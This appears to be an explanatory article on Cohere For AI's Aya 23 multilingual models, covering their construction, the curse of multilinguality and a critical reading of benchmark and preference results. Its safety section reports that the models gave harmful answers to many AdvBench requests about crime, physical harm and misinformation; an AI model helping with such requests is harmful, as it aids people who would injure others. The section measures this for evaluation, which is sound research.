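# Aya 23: Cohere For AI's trade-off between language depth and breadth

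## What Aya 23 is and how it was built

Aya 23 is a pair of multilingual language models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 35 billion, that follow instructions in 23 languages. Cohere For AI (now Cohere Labs), the research lab of the AI company Cohere, released both on 23 May 2024. The models have open weights, which means that anyone who accepts the terms can download their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Cohere's *C4AI Launches Aya 23, 8B and 35B Parameter Open Weights Release* (2024) presented the pair as a move from breadth, the number of languages a model serves, to depth, how well it performs in each. The lab's previous model, Aya 101, covered 101 languages. The lab estimates that the 23 languages still reach nearly half of the world's population.

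Models like Aya 23 are trained in at least two stages. The first and by far the largest is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. The resulting base model has learned a lot of grammar and many facts, but it continues a user's text instead of answering it, so it may follow a question with another question. Instruction fine-tuning addresses this by training the base model further on pairs of prompts and good answers.

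The technical report *Aya 23* (Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues, 2024) describes two obstacles to building multilingual models: few strong multilingual base models exist, and there is little instruction data outside a handful of languages. The Aya project first worked on the shortage of data, with nearly 3,000 volunteers from 110 countries writing and correcting prompts and answers in their own languages. It had to rely on what was already available for the base model.

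### Aya 101 and mT5

Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues introduced Aya 101 in *Aya Model* (February 2024). It has 13 billion parameters and covers 101 languages, 51 of which they class as lower-resourced, meaning that little digital text exists for training. They built it on the largest version of mT5, a model from Google Research. They conceded that newer models were stronger, but chose mT5 because no other open generative model covered as many languages, and because models adapt poorly to languages absent from their pre-training data. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese language models, lists two open-weight families that have since surpassed mT5's coverage, both from 2025: Alibaba's Qwen3, pre-trained on 119 languages, and Google DeepMind's Gemma 3, which supports more than 140.

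Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) pre-trained mT5 on about 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Some languages had far more text than others, so they sampled each language L with a probability p(L) proportional to |L|^α, where |L| is the number of examples in that language. With α = 1, the model would see languages in proportion to their text. They set α to 0.3, so a language with a thousand times as much text as another comes up only about eight times as often. Since the total amount of training stays the same, small languages get more of it than they would with α = 1, and large ones get less.

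According to Aryabumi and colleagues, by 2024 this base had outdated knowledge and inadequate performance. Both Aya reports date mT5 to 2019, but its paper appeared in October 2020, and its pre-training text came from every monthly web scrape that Common Crawl had released by then. On either date, that text contained nothing about the three years before Aya 101 came out. Performance was inadequate because many stronger models had appeared since mT5. Aryabumi and colleagues also blame the "curse of multilinguality", the fall in per-language performance as a model of fixed size takes on more languages.

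### The Command models and the choice of languages

Cohere For AI built Aya 23 on its parent company's Command series, which Cohere had pre-trained on text in 23 languages. The larger Aya 23 model is a further fine-tuned version of Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model from March 2024. In its launch note, *Command R*, Cohere aimed that model at businesses that want a model to answer from retrieved documents and use software tools. Aryabumi and colleagues say the 8-billion-parameter model's base is also from the Command series, but they don't name it.

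They also don't specify which version of Command R they started from. The version Cohere published had already gone through instruction fine-tuning and preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers people prefer. If the lab started from that version, Aya 23 could already follow instructions to some degree before it was trained on any Aya data.

Command R's model card divides the 23 languages into two groups. Cohere optimised the model for ten of them: English, French, Spanish, Italian, German, Brazilian Portuguese, Japanese, Korean, simplified Chinese and Arabic. The pre-training data also included Russian, Polish, Turkish, Vietnamese, Dutch, Czech, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Romanian, Greek, Hindi, Hebrew and Persian. The Aya 23 list is the same, except that it names traditional Chinese alongside simplified. In *Command R+*, a post on the next model in the series, Aya 23 co-author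 Sebastian Ruder describes the first ten as the key languages of global business. His description suggests that commercial demand did much to shape the list.

Cohere's *Model Card for Aya-23-8B* presents all 23 languages as supported, without this distinction. The amount of pre-training text in each language is unknown. The *Command-R* entry in the OSAI Index, which grades AI releases by their openness, found no documentation, listing or audit of the data.

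Aryabumi and colleagues say they chose languages to match Command R's pre-training because adding languages afterwards is known to be difficult. They cite two studies for this, but the studies' conclusions differ somewhat.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMA Beyond English*, studied Chinese versions of LLaMA, a mostly English model from Meta. Versions further pre-trained on 30 billion or 100 billion tokens, largely Chinese, scored about the same as the original on three sets of exam questions that test knowledge. Improving answer quality took much less training. After fine-tuning on 950,000 Chinese instructions, the original LLaMA scored 2.38 out of 3 for answer quality, against 2.46 for the version with 100 billion extra tokens. So a model can learn to write decent Chinese quickly without learning much more about the world. However, further pre-training on about half a billion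 tokens of Chinese alone raised LLaMA's perplexity on English (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 14.7 to 198.8. Mixing languages in the further training largely avoids this damage.

Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM+1*, were more optimistic. They added eight languages to BLOOM, an open model that covers 46, using at most 100,000 text samples for each. Performance in the new languages generally improved, whatever their script or language family. The exception was Guarani, an indigenous South American language for which they had only 30,000 sentences. Only models above 3 billion parameters improved in it. Yong and colleagues concluded that the amount of data matters most. Their result supports a weaker claim than Aryabumi and colleagues make. A lab with plenty of text could probably add a language like Thai or Bulgarian to a finished base model, at least for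 the fairly simple tasks that Yong and colleagues tested, but it would struggle with languages that have little text, which most need the help.

### Architecture and vocabulary

Aya 23 also differs from its predecessor in architecture. mT5 is an encoder-decoder, in which one half of the network reads the whole input and the other half writes the output. It was trained to fill in gaps, with 15% of the tokens hidden in stretches of about three. Aya 23 is decoder-only, like most recent language models. A single stack of layers processes both the prompt and the answer, and the model is trained to predict the next token.

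A multilingual model's vocabulary deserves more attention than it usually gets. The vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens into which a program called the tokenizer cuts text. If the list consists mainly of English words, a Greek or Hindi sentence breaks into many small fragments, and the model needs more steps to read and write it. Ruder points out that this also costs users more money, because providers charge by the token. In his comparison, the Command R+ tokenizer compressed non-English text much better than those of OpenAI and the French company Mistral.

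Aya 23 has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens for 23 languages, while mT5 has 250,000 for 101. That is roughly 11,000 tokens per language in Aya 23 and 2,500 in mT5, though languages that share a script also share many tokens. Aya 23's developers trained its tokenizer on a language-balanced sample of the pre-training data. The tokenizer converts characters to one standard encoding (an accented letter can otherwise exist in two forms that look identical) and splits numbers into single digits.

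A big vocabulary takes up parameters. The model stores a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for every token. In the 8B model each vector has 4,096 entries, and 256,000 × 4,096 comes to about 1.05 billion of the model's 8.03 billion parameters, or 13%. The 35B model spends twice as many, 2.1 billion, but that is only 6% of its total. (The report's table prints the vector length of the larger model as 8,012. The parameter count only works out with 8,192, so this is a misprint.)

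Later work from the same lab suggests that a tokenizer can do more for languages outside pre-training than Aya 23's was built to do. In *One Tokenizer To Rule Them All*, Abagyan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models mainly on the languages of one region, giving some a tokenizer for those languages and others a tokenizer for all 62 languages in the study. After further training on the remaining languages, the models with the broad tokenizer had win rates 18.9% higher on average in the added languages. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, here another AI model, prefers one answer to another. In the original languages the difference was 0.3%. The models with the broad tokenizer had also seen a little text in the added languages during pre-training, but a clear advantage remained when the researchers removed that text. Tokenizers that cover too few languages may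 therefore explain some of the difficulty that limited Aya 23 to Command R's list of languages.

The 8B model also uses grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory needed to run it. As a language model generates text, it stores two sets of numbers, keys and values, for every earlier token. Its attention heads use these to draw on the earlier text. Normally each head has its own keys and values, but in each layer of the 8B model, the 32 heads share them in groups of four, which cuts the memory for them to a quarter. At 16-bit precision and the full context of 8,192 tokens, that memory falls from about 4.3 gigabytes to 1.1. The 35B model does not share keys and values between heads and needs about 10.7 gigabytes for them, in addition to the memory for its much larger weights. Aryabumi and colleagues say models above 13 billion parameters are hard to run on consumer hardware, so the 8B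 model is the only practical one for many users.

The remaining choices, such as the activation function and how the network encodes word order, affect speed, stability and general quality, and have little to do with the number of languages.

### Fine-tuning data and the training run

The instruction data comes largely from the Aya 101 project, cut down to the 23 languages. It has four sources.

| Source | Examples | Share of the pool |
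|---|---|---|
| Templated datasets | 55.7 million | 95.2% |
| Synthetic answers from Command R+ | 1.63 million | 2.8% |
| Translated datasets | 1.1 million | 1.9% |
| Human-written pairs | 55,000 | 0.1% |

Templated examples start from existing research datasets. A template might turn a news article and its summary into a request to summarise the article, with the summary as the answer. This produces millions of examples from 161 datasets at little cost, but many of the answers are short and formulaic. The translated examples are machine translations of popular English instruction datasets, capped at 3,000 per dataset and language so that no dataset dominates. The human-written pairs come from the volunteers.

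The synthetic data changed most from Aya 101. For the earlier model, a Cohere model answered prompts in English and a translation system translated the answers into 93 languages. For Aya 23, the lab translated only the prompts. Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters, then generated answers directly in each of the 23 languages, under an exemption from Cohere's terms of use. This should remove much of the stiffness of machine translation. It also means the 35B model was trained partly on the output of a model three times its size.

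Humans wrote only 55,000 of the pool's roughly 58.5 million examples, or 0.09%. Their share of the training may have been larger, because developers decide how often to draw from each source and can repeat a small one many times. Üstün and colleagues did this with Aya 101, whose pool had about the same human-written share. In the mixtures they tested, the human-written pairs made up between 10% and 25% of the training budget, so the model saw each pair roughly 13 to 31 times. Aryabumi and colleagues do not give the weights for Aya 23, so nobody outside the lab can tell how much of its training used the volunteers' work.

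The lab fine-tuned the base models for only 13,200 steps, with 64 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. Each sequence held about 12 examples on average, for a total of about 10.5 million samples. Aya 101's training used about 25 million samples, with sequences of 1,024 tokens. Divided evenly among the languages each model covers, however, Aya 23's total comes to about 457,000 samples per language, compared with 248,000 for Aya 101.

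The training format marks which text comes from the user and which from the chatbot, and answers get worse if a user leaves the markers out. Despite this format, Aryabumi and colleagues trained Aya 23 to answer one instruction at a time and did not optimise it for longer conversations.

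## The case for fewer languages, and the results against Aya 101

Aryabumi and colleagues argue that Aya 101 covered too many languages for its size. All the languages in a model share its parameters, so a model that covers fewer languages should have more capacity to learn each one. For someone who uses a model only in Turkish, training it on Zulu helps if it improves the model's Turkish, and hurts if it takes up capacity that Turkish needs.

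The lab already suspected that Aya 101, with 13 billion parameters, was "severely under-capacity" for so many languages. Üstün and colleagues had fine-tuned mT5 at three sizes, and average accuracy on types of task absent from the fine-tuning data rose from 45.9% with 1.2 billion parameters to 73.9% with 13 billion. They couldn't test their suspicion on a larger mT5 because none exists.

### The curse of multilinguality

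Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) coined the term "curse of multilinguality" in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They pre-trained networks of the same size on 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages and tested them on XNLI, a benchmark of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Every set included the same seven languages, among them English, French, Swahili and Urdu, so the researchers could measure how adding languages affected performance on those seven.

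Going from 7 to 15 languages raised accuracy, especially in the low-resource languages. This is positive transfer, in which what a model learns from one language also helps it with another. Spanish and Portuguese, for instance, share much of their vocabulary and grammar, so a model trained on one also learns something about the other.

Beyond 15 languages, sharing a model hurt more than it helped, and accuracy fell in both high-resource and low-resource languages. Overall accuracy dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100.

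To test whether a lack of capacity caused the drop, Conneau and colleagues widened the layers of the 30-language model from 768 units to 960, and those of the 100-language model to 1,152. The 30-language model caught up with the 7-language one, but the 100-language model did not. The researchers attributed this to its vocabulary, because every model had 150,000 tokens regardless of how many languages shared them. In a separate test with 100 languages, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and shrank the rest of the network to keep the total size constant. Accuracy rose by 2.8%.

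The training text also matters. In the same experiments, Conneau and colleagues raised the 7-language model's accuracy from 71.8% to 76.2% by training it on web pages instead of Wikipedia. That gain is slightly larger than the loss from adding 93 languages.

Later studies support the capacity explanation. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Adding languages made the models worse at predicting text in each one, but less so for larger models. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) removes two other possible causes. Its models read text as images, so they have no vocabulary to divide among languages, and each language kept the same amount of data and compute as more were added. Performance in the four original languages still fell on all five benchmarks, and using a larger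 model more than reversed the loss. The curse also appears on much narrower tasks, such as converting informal spelling to standard spelling. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), results on that task peaked at two or three languages on average and then declined.

In theory, adding languages could take much less of a model's capacity. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meaning needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. If the space is proportional to that logarithm, going from 23 languages to 101 would take about 1.5 times the space for 4.4 times as many languages. The paper also reports that trained models do suffer from the curse, to a degree that depends on the data, the compute and the test.

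Aya 101 has 0.13 billion parameters per language (13 ÷ 101), the smaller Aya 23 model has 0.35 billion (8 ÷ 23) and the larger one has 1.5 billion (35 ÷ 23). These ratios are only illustrative, because no parameter belongs to a single language, and they can be a poor guide to performance. Conneau and colleagues' widened 30-language model matched the 7-language model, although each layer had only about 1.6 times as many weights for more than four times as many languages.

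### Test results

| Test | What the model has to do | Aya 101 (13B) | Aya 23 8B | Aya 23 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen tasks (% correct) | Pick the likelier cause or effect, the right story ending, or what a pronoun refers to | 62.1 | 67.6 | 70.8 |
| Multilingual MMLU (% correct) | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 41.1 | 48.2 | 58.2 |
| MGSM (% correct) | Solve grade-school maths problems | 8.1 | 36.6 | 53.7 |
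| FLORES, into English (spBLEU) | Translate sentences | 35.9 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| FLORES, from English (spBLEU) | Translate sentences | 30.4 | 34.8 | 37.8 |
| XLSum (RougeL) | Summarise news articles | 27.5 | 27.5 | 30.9 |

The unseen tasks come from three datasets, and the fine-tuning data contained nothing similar. Each question has two options, so guessing scores about 50%. MMLU has four options per question, which lowers that to about 25%. ChatGPT translated the MMLU questions from English, and Aryabumi and colleagues used 14 of the languages. MGSM has 250 problems, translated by people. The model is given five worked solutions and must write its own in the same language. The scores for translation and summaries measure overlap with a reference text, and the models had been trained on other examples of both tasks.

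The 8B model is the more telling comparison because it has fewer parameters than Aya 101. It does better on everything except summaries, where the two are level. The largest difference is in maths, where Aya 101 solved about one problem in twelve. Prompt length may explain some of that difference. Aya 101 was fine-tuned on inputs of at most 1,024 tokens, which Üstün and colleagues say limits it on longer ones, and the five worked solutions in the maths prompts can take up much of that length.

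The result on unseen tasks is less reliable than it looks. Üstün and colleagues had tested Aya 101 on the same three datasets a few months earlier and reported scores that average 79.1%, which is 17 points above its score in the table and also above the 35B model's. Aryabumi and colleagues acknowledge that they used different prompts and a different evaluation framework. They tested all their models in the same way, so the comparison is fair in that sense, but if a change of set-up can lower one model's score by 17 points, a lead of 5 or 9 points could easily depend on the set-up too. Aya 101's MMLU scores changed much less between the two papers.

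These averages also include languages that Aya 23 doesn't cover. XCOPA, the dataset on causes and effects, has eleven languages, and six of them are outside the 23, including Swahili, Tamil and Thai. The 8B model averaged 59.8% on XCOPA, against 59.7% for Aya 101. XWinograd, the dataset on pronouns, has six languages, all among the 23, and the 8B model averaged 80.7% on it, against 66.3% for Aya 101. One would expect this difference if Aya 23 gave up breadth for depth, though the two datasets also test different things.

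Aryabumi and colleagues summarise the improvement over Aya 101 as up to 14% on discriminative tasks (the unseen tasks in the table), up to 20% on generative tasks, up to 41.6% on MMLU and 6.6 times in maths. These figures are all relative and come from the 35B model, which has 2.7 times as many parameters as Aya 101. On MMLU, for example, the 41.6% gain is a rise of 17.1 percentage points, from 41.1 to 58.2. The 8B model's relative gain on MMLU is 17%, and in maths it scores 4.5 times as high as Aya 101. The 20% figure matches the gain in translation into English (43.0 against 35.9), but translation from English improved by 24%, so "up to 20%" understates the result.

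### What people preferred, and what GPT-4 preferred

Benchmarks with fixed answers don't measure how well a model writes, so Aryabumi and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 200 open-ended prompts per language. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4 in ten languages and professional annotators in five.

The two kinds of judge disagreed about how much better Aya 23 is. GPT-4 preferred the 8B model to Aya 101 on 82.4% of prompts and Aya 101 on 14.3%. The annotators preferred the 8B model on 50.8% and Aya 101 on 35.6%:

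| Annotators' preference (%) | English | French | Hindi | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 43.0 | 56.1 | 43.0 | 59.5 | 52.5 |
| Aya 101 | 44.0 | 33.8 | 37.0 | 31.0 | 32.0 |

In English, the annotators' preferences for the 8B model and Aya 101 differed by one percentage point, or about two prompts, which is too few to show a real difference. GPT-4 preferred the 8B model on 82% of the English prompts. Aryabumi and colleagues write that the Aya 23 models beat Aya 101 in every language the annotators judged, but this is not true of the 8B model in English.

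The choice of languages does not explain the gap between GPT-4 and the annotators. In the five languages that the annotators judged, GPT-4 chose the 8B model 83.4% of the time on average, more often than in all ten. Ties explain a little of the gap, since the annotators called 13.6% of the comparisons a tie and GPT-4 only 3.3%. Without the ties, the annotators chose the 8B model 59% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 85% of the time.

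Another difference is that the annotators judged intermediate versions of Aya 23, because human evaluation takes time and the lab had not finished training. Aryabumi and colleagues expected the final models to do better, which is plausible, but they published no human ratings of those models, so it is hard to tell how much better they are.

GPT-4's ratings may also be too generous. When Üstün and colleagues compared Aya 101 with older models, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 70% to 77% of the time, about as often as the human raters agreed with one another. But it favoured Aya 101 more consistently than they did, even for some answers that contained severe errors. Aya 101's answers were longer than its rivals', which the researchers thought had probably affected GPT-4's ratings to some extent. The same could have happened with Aya 23, whose answer lengths Aryabumi and colleagues don't report.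 The final 8B model's real advantage with human readers probably lies somewhere between the two sets of figures.

The annotators preferred the 35B model to Aya 101 on 57.6% of prompts and preferred Aya 101 on 30.8%. The 35B model also won clearly in English. Its lead over the 8B model was small, at 41.7% to 37.1%, and in Spanish the annotators slightly preferred the 8B model.

### Gemma, Mistral and Mixtral

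Aya 101 was fairly easy to beat by May 2024. Aryabumi and colleagues also compared Aya 23 with popular open-weight models built on more modern base models than Aya 101's. They compared the 8B model with two models of about 7 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 1.1 and Mistral's Mistral 7B. They compared the 35B model with Mixtral, also from Mistral, which has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion of them for each token. Mixtral officially supports just five languages: English, French, Italian, German and Spanish.

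| Test | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B | Aya 23 8B | Mixtral | Aya 23 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen tasks | 66.0 | 65.2 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Multilingual MMLU | 47.6 | 44.6 | 48.2 | 57.1 | 58.2 |
| MGSM | 34.0 | 27.9 | 36.6 | 50.2 | 53.7 |
| FLORES, into English | 32.0 | 31.1 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 43.0 |
| FLORES, from English | 25.6 | 21.0 | 34.8 | 28.9 | 37.8 |
| XLSum | 13.0 | 6.3 | 27.5 | 7.1 | 30.9 |

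On the first three tests, Aya 23 leads its closest rival by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Its leads in translation and summarization are much larger, but Mistral 7B and Mixtral scored low on summaries mostly because they often answered in English when the article was in another language. That is a serious fault for someone who wants a summary in Turkish, but it doesn't show that the models understood the article less well.

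The average MMLU scores obscure a split between European languages and the rest. Mixtral beats the 35B model in German (63.7% to 60.4%), French (64.9% to 62.0%) and Spanish (65.2% to 61.6%), but the 35B model wins by wider margins in Arabic (53.9% to 41.8%), Hindi (47.8% to 37.8%) and Vietnamese (55.3% to 48.8%). Of the 14 languages, Mixtral leads in all nine European ones, including Dutch, Romanian, Russian and Ukrainian, which it doesn't officially support, while the 35B model leads in the other five, which also include Indonesian and Chinese.

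Aryabumi and colleagues wrongly claim in their introduction that the 35B model achieves the highest results across all the tasks and languages covered. It does have the highest average on every test, but Mixtral beats it in 9 of the 14 MMLU languages and in Japanese maths (24.4% to 22.8%). GPT-4 also chose Mixtral's answers more often in English, French and Spanish, although overall it chose the 35B model's on 60.9% of prompts and Mixtral's on 35.2%.

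The Aya 23 paper also reports that the 8B model has the highest MMLU score in its class in 11 of the 14 languages, but its own table shows 9. Gemma is ahead in Spanish, French, Hindi, Portuguese and Chinese. In six of the nine languages where the 8B model leads, the margin is less than one percentage point, so it is fairer to call the two models level on this test.

GPT-4 was much more favourable to the 8B model in open-ended writing, preferring it to Gemma on 65.0% of prompts and to Mistral 7B on 65.2%. The annotators compared the Aya models only with one another, so there is no human check on these figures. GPT-4 and the annotators differed so much over Aya 101 that a 65% win rate is weak evidence that people would prefer the 8B model.

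Readers can catch these errors because Aryabumi and colleagues published scores for each language, which few developers do. In an audit of 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) names the Aya family, including Aya 23, as the best example of open reporting. The audit also found that even the most transparent open-weight developers rarely report whether multilingual test questions leaked into their training data, which would inflate the scores.

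### Safety and toxicity

Aya 23 was also less likely than Aya 101 to help with harmful requests. Aryabumi and colleagues gave the models 120 prompts from multilingual AdvBench, a set of requests involving crime, physical harm and misinformation, in six languages. GPT-4 judged 84.0% of Aya 101's answers harmful, compared with 51.9% for the 8B model and 26.2% for the 35B model. The rate fell in every language, but unevenly. The 35B model gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the prompts in Arabic and 40.0% in Italian. On average, the rate fell by more than half for the 35B model and by 38% for the 8B model, although Aryabumi and colleagues report an average fall of at least half.

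The lab did not train any of the three models specifically for safety during multilingual fine-tuning. Aryabumi and colleagues say the models saw only incidental examples of safe behaviour, in answers generated by Command R+. They suggest the 35B model did better because its larger capacity helped safe behaviour carry over between languages. It may also have inherited some refusals from Command R's preference training.

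Both Aya 23 models were much less safe than Aya Safe, a second version of Aya 101 that Üstün and colleagues had made by adding examples of refusals in many languages to its fine-tuning data. Aya Safe's rate of harmful answers was about 5%, compared with 84.0% for the original Aya 101, but it scored up to 3.2 points lower on the general benchmarks.

The results on toxicity are mixed. Aryabumi and colleagues had the models complete sentences about groups of people defined by gender, ethnicity or religion. They sampled 25 completions of each prompt and scored them with Perspective API, an automatic tool for detecting abusive text. For each prompt, they recorded the worst score and whether at least one completion counted as toxic. Aya 23 generally did better than Aya 101 in German, French, Dutch, Portuguese and Chinese, but slightly worse in English. Its English descriptions of Asian and Latino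 people tended to be less toxic than Aya 101's, but it was much more likely to produce toxic descriptions of Black and white people, especially women.

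## How much of the gain came from covering fewer languages

Aya 23 covers fewer languages than Aya 101, but Cohere For AI also changed the base model, architecture, size and fine-tuning data. It published no pair of models that differ only in the number of languages, so Aryabumi and colleagues' results can't show how much of the improvement comes from covering fewer languages.

| | Aya 101 | Aya 23 |
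|---|---|---|
| Languages | 101 | 23 |
| Base model | mT5 (2020) | Cohere's Command series (Command R dates from March 2024) |
| Architecture | Encoder-decoder | Decoder-only |
| Parameters | 13 billion | 8 billion or 35 billion |
| Pre-training text | About 1 trillion tokens of web text | Undisclosed |
| Synthetic answers | English answers, machine-translated | Direct answers in each language from Command R+ |
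| Fine-tuning sequences | 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens |

Aryabumi and colleagues explain the gains inconsistently. In their introduction, they attribute them to relief from the curse of multilinguality, but when they discuss individual results, they mostly credit the base model. They write that GPT-4's preference for the 8B model over Aya 101 shows "the significant impact of a stronger pre-trained model", and they explain the maths scores the same way. They credit both the base model and the smaller set of languages only for the unseen tasks.

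### What a newer base model is worth

The other models Cohere For AI tested give a rough idea of how much a newer base model can do by itself. Google pre-trained Gemma 7B on 6 trillion tokens, mostly English, and does not explicitly claim that it supports other languages. Yet its lead over Aya 101 on multilingual MMLU and in maths is about 90% as large as Aya 23 8B's.

The lab argues that covering fewer languages leaves more capacity for each, but this doesn't explain why Gemma, a mostly English model, answers questions in Ukrainian better than Aya 101 (46.0% against 41.0%). Gemma's result therefore doesn't support the lab's argument, even though the model concentrates on one language.

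Bactrian-X, another model in the comparison, shows how much an older base model lowers scores. It is the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, fine-tuned on 3.4 million examples in 52 languages. It scored 29.9% on multilingual MMLU, not far above guessing, and 5.3% in maths. Mistral 7B, a newer model of about the same size, scored 44.6% and 27.9%. The two models were also fine-tuned differently, but the gap between them on MMLU is twice the gap between Aya 101 and Aya 23 8B.

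In translation, Gemma did worse than Aya 101 in both directions and Aya 23 8B did better, so a strong, mostly English base model is not enough. The choice of languages is more likely to have made a large difference in translation than in maths, but a better base model trained on the same languages could also have produced Aya 23's lead.

### Improving Aya 23 without changing its languages

Later work from the same lab shows how much a model can improve while the number of languages stays at 23. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) gave Aya 23 8B preference training, which it had not had before. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages and collected two answers to each. Cohere's older Command model wrote one in English, which was then machine-translated, and Command R+ wrote the other directly in the prompt's language. A reward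 model then scored both answers to determine which was better.

The most successful method had Aya 23 write new answers during training and used the reward model's scores to adjust it. The best run used prompts in only five languages: English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers on 54.4% of prompts and the original's on 35.8%, averaged over all 23 languages. The result was about the same in the 18 languages missing from the preference data.

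That is a lead of nearly 19 points with the same base model, architecture, size and languages. It is much smaller than the 68-point lead Aya 23 8B had over Aya 101 when GPT-4 was the judge, but it shows that ratings of open-ended writing depend a lot on the last stages of training. Knowledge barely changed, with multilingual MMLU going from 48.2% to 48.0%, and maths fell from 36.6% to 35.1%. Differences in late-stage training could therefore explain better ratings for writing, but they do not explain Aya 23's gains in knowledge and maths well.

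The experiment is also relevant to the lab's switch from translated to directly generated synthetic answers, because the preference pairs make almost the same comparison. The translated answer lost 91% of the time, partly because Command R+ is a better model than Command. Synthetic answers were only a small part of Aya 23's data pool, but the switch probably still improved Aya 23's writing, and the lab could have made the same change while covering 101 languages.

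Dang and colleagues also varied the number of languages in the preference data while keeping the total at 50,000 examples. The trained model beat the original on 46.4% of prompts when the data was only in English, 54.4% with five languages and 54.0% with all 23. Spreading the examples over 23 languages instead of five therefore lowered the win rate by only 0.4 percentage points. However, the original model already covered all 23 languages, so this result is weak evidence about how adding languages in pre-training affects performance.

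The lab's next models, Aya Expanse (October 2024), covered the same 23 languages and improved on Aya 23, using methods that included multilingual preference training.

### Changing only the number of languages

To isolate the effect of the number of languages, researchers need to train otherwise identical models. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, using models of 3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. They kept English at 40% of the text and divided the rest among the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 languages with the most text in their corpus.

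Foroutan and colleagues divided the training text among languages in two ways. Under the natural distribution, each language appears in proportion to the text available. Temperature sampling makes the shares more equal by raising each language's amount of text to a power below 1, as Google did for mT5. Foroutan and colleagues used an exponent of 0.30 (1 divided by a temperature of 3.3), almost exactly mT5's value. Their results with temperature sampling are therefore more relevant to Aya 101, which was built on mT5.

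| Languages | English loss, natural | English loss, temperature | English benchmarks, natural (%) | English benchmarks, temperature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1 | 43.2 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 49.1 | 42.4 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6 | 42.1 |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Under the natural distribution, loss was the same with 400 languages as with 25. This is not very surprising, because the languages added last have so little text that they hardly change the mix. With temperature sampling, loss rose steadily but only slightly. Going from 25 languages to 100, roughly the difference between Aya 23 and Aya 101, added only 0.012.

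The benchmark scores have a margin of error of about ±1.9 points and show no clear effect of the number of languages, but they differ by six or seven points between the two sampling methods. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits under the natural distribution because related languages such as German and French get more text. But with 25 languages the two models have almost the same loss, so the large gap in their scores is odd. Comparisons within a column are therefore safer.

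English had an advantage in these experiments because it kept its 40 billion tokens however many languages the researchers added, while the other languages shared the remaining 60 billion. Under the natural distribution, the other languages' loss stayed stable. With temperature sampling, their loss rose by up to about 0.1 as the number of languages grew from 25 to 400, because the new languages replaced much more of the existing languages' text. The increase was smaller when the researchers kept the amount of text for the existing languages constant at each step.

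A further experiment with 30 languages supports the same conclusion. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, performance in the other languages fell once English made up half or more of the data. But when the researchers kept 90 billion non-English tokens and added English to them, performance in the other languages barely fell, even when English reached 60% of the data. At this scale, losing training text hurt performance in a language more than sharing the model did.

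Foroutan and colleagues conclude that the curse of multilinguality comes from limited capacity and from giving too much weight to noisy text in small languages, rather than from the number of languages itself. Limited capacity was already the standard explanation, but the emphasis on data quality is newer. They did not fine-tune their models to follow instructions, and their 3-billion-parameter model is much smaller than either Aya 23 model.

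### A formula for the cost of more languages

The curse that Longpre and colleagues found is mild. They measured it in 120 of their experiments, on twelve mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, and then fitted a formula to the loss in each language:

L = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

Here K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens in the language concerned. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are positive constants.

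The middle term is the loss from limited capacity. It shrinks as the model gets larger and grows as the model covers more languages, since the exponent 0.11 is positive. The last term is the loss from limited data. It shrinks with more text in the language and, because the exponent is −0.04, also shrinks a little as the number of languages grows, an effect called positive transfer. Going from 23 languages to 101 with the same model size and the same text per language would raise the capacity term by 18% and lower the data term by 6%.

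The formula also gives the cheapest way to add languages without making the existing ones worse. Longpre and colleagues work this out for four times as many languages, which takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens. They don't calculate the step from 23 languages to 101, but it follows from their numbers. It is a factor of 4.39, and their example implies exponents of about 0.24 for parameters and 0.73 for tokens:

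- Parameters: 4.39^0.24 ≈ 1.4 times as many
- Total training tokens: 4.39^0.73 ≈ 2.9 times as many
- Compute, which is proportional to parameters times tokens: 4.39^0.97 ≈ 4.2 times as much

Each language would then need about a third less text than before, because training on the other languages makes up for some of it. The calculation assumes that every language gets an equal share of the training, which was true in Longpre and colleagues' experiments but not for mT5. It also extends the formula to 101 languages, though the largest mixture Longpre and colleagues tested had 50.

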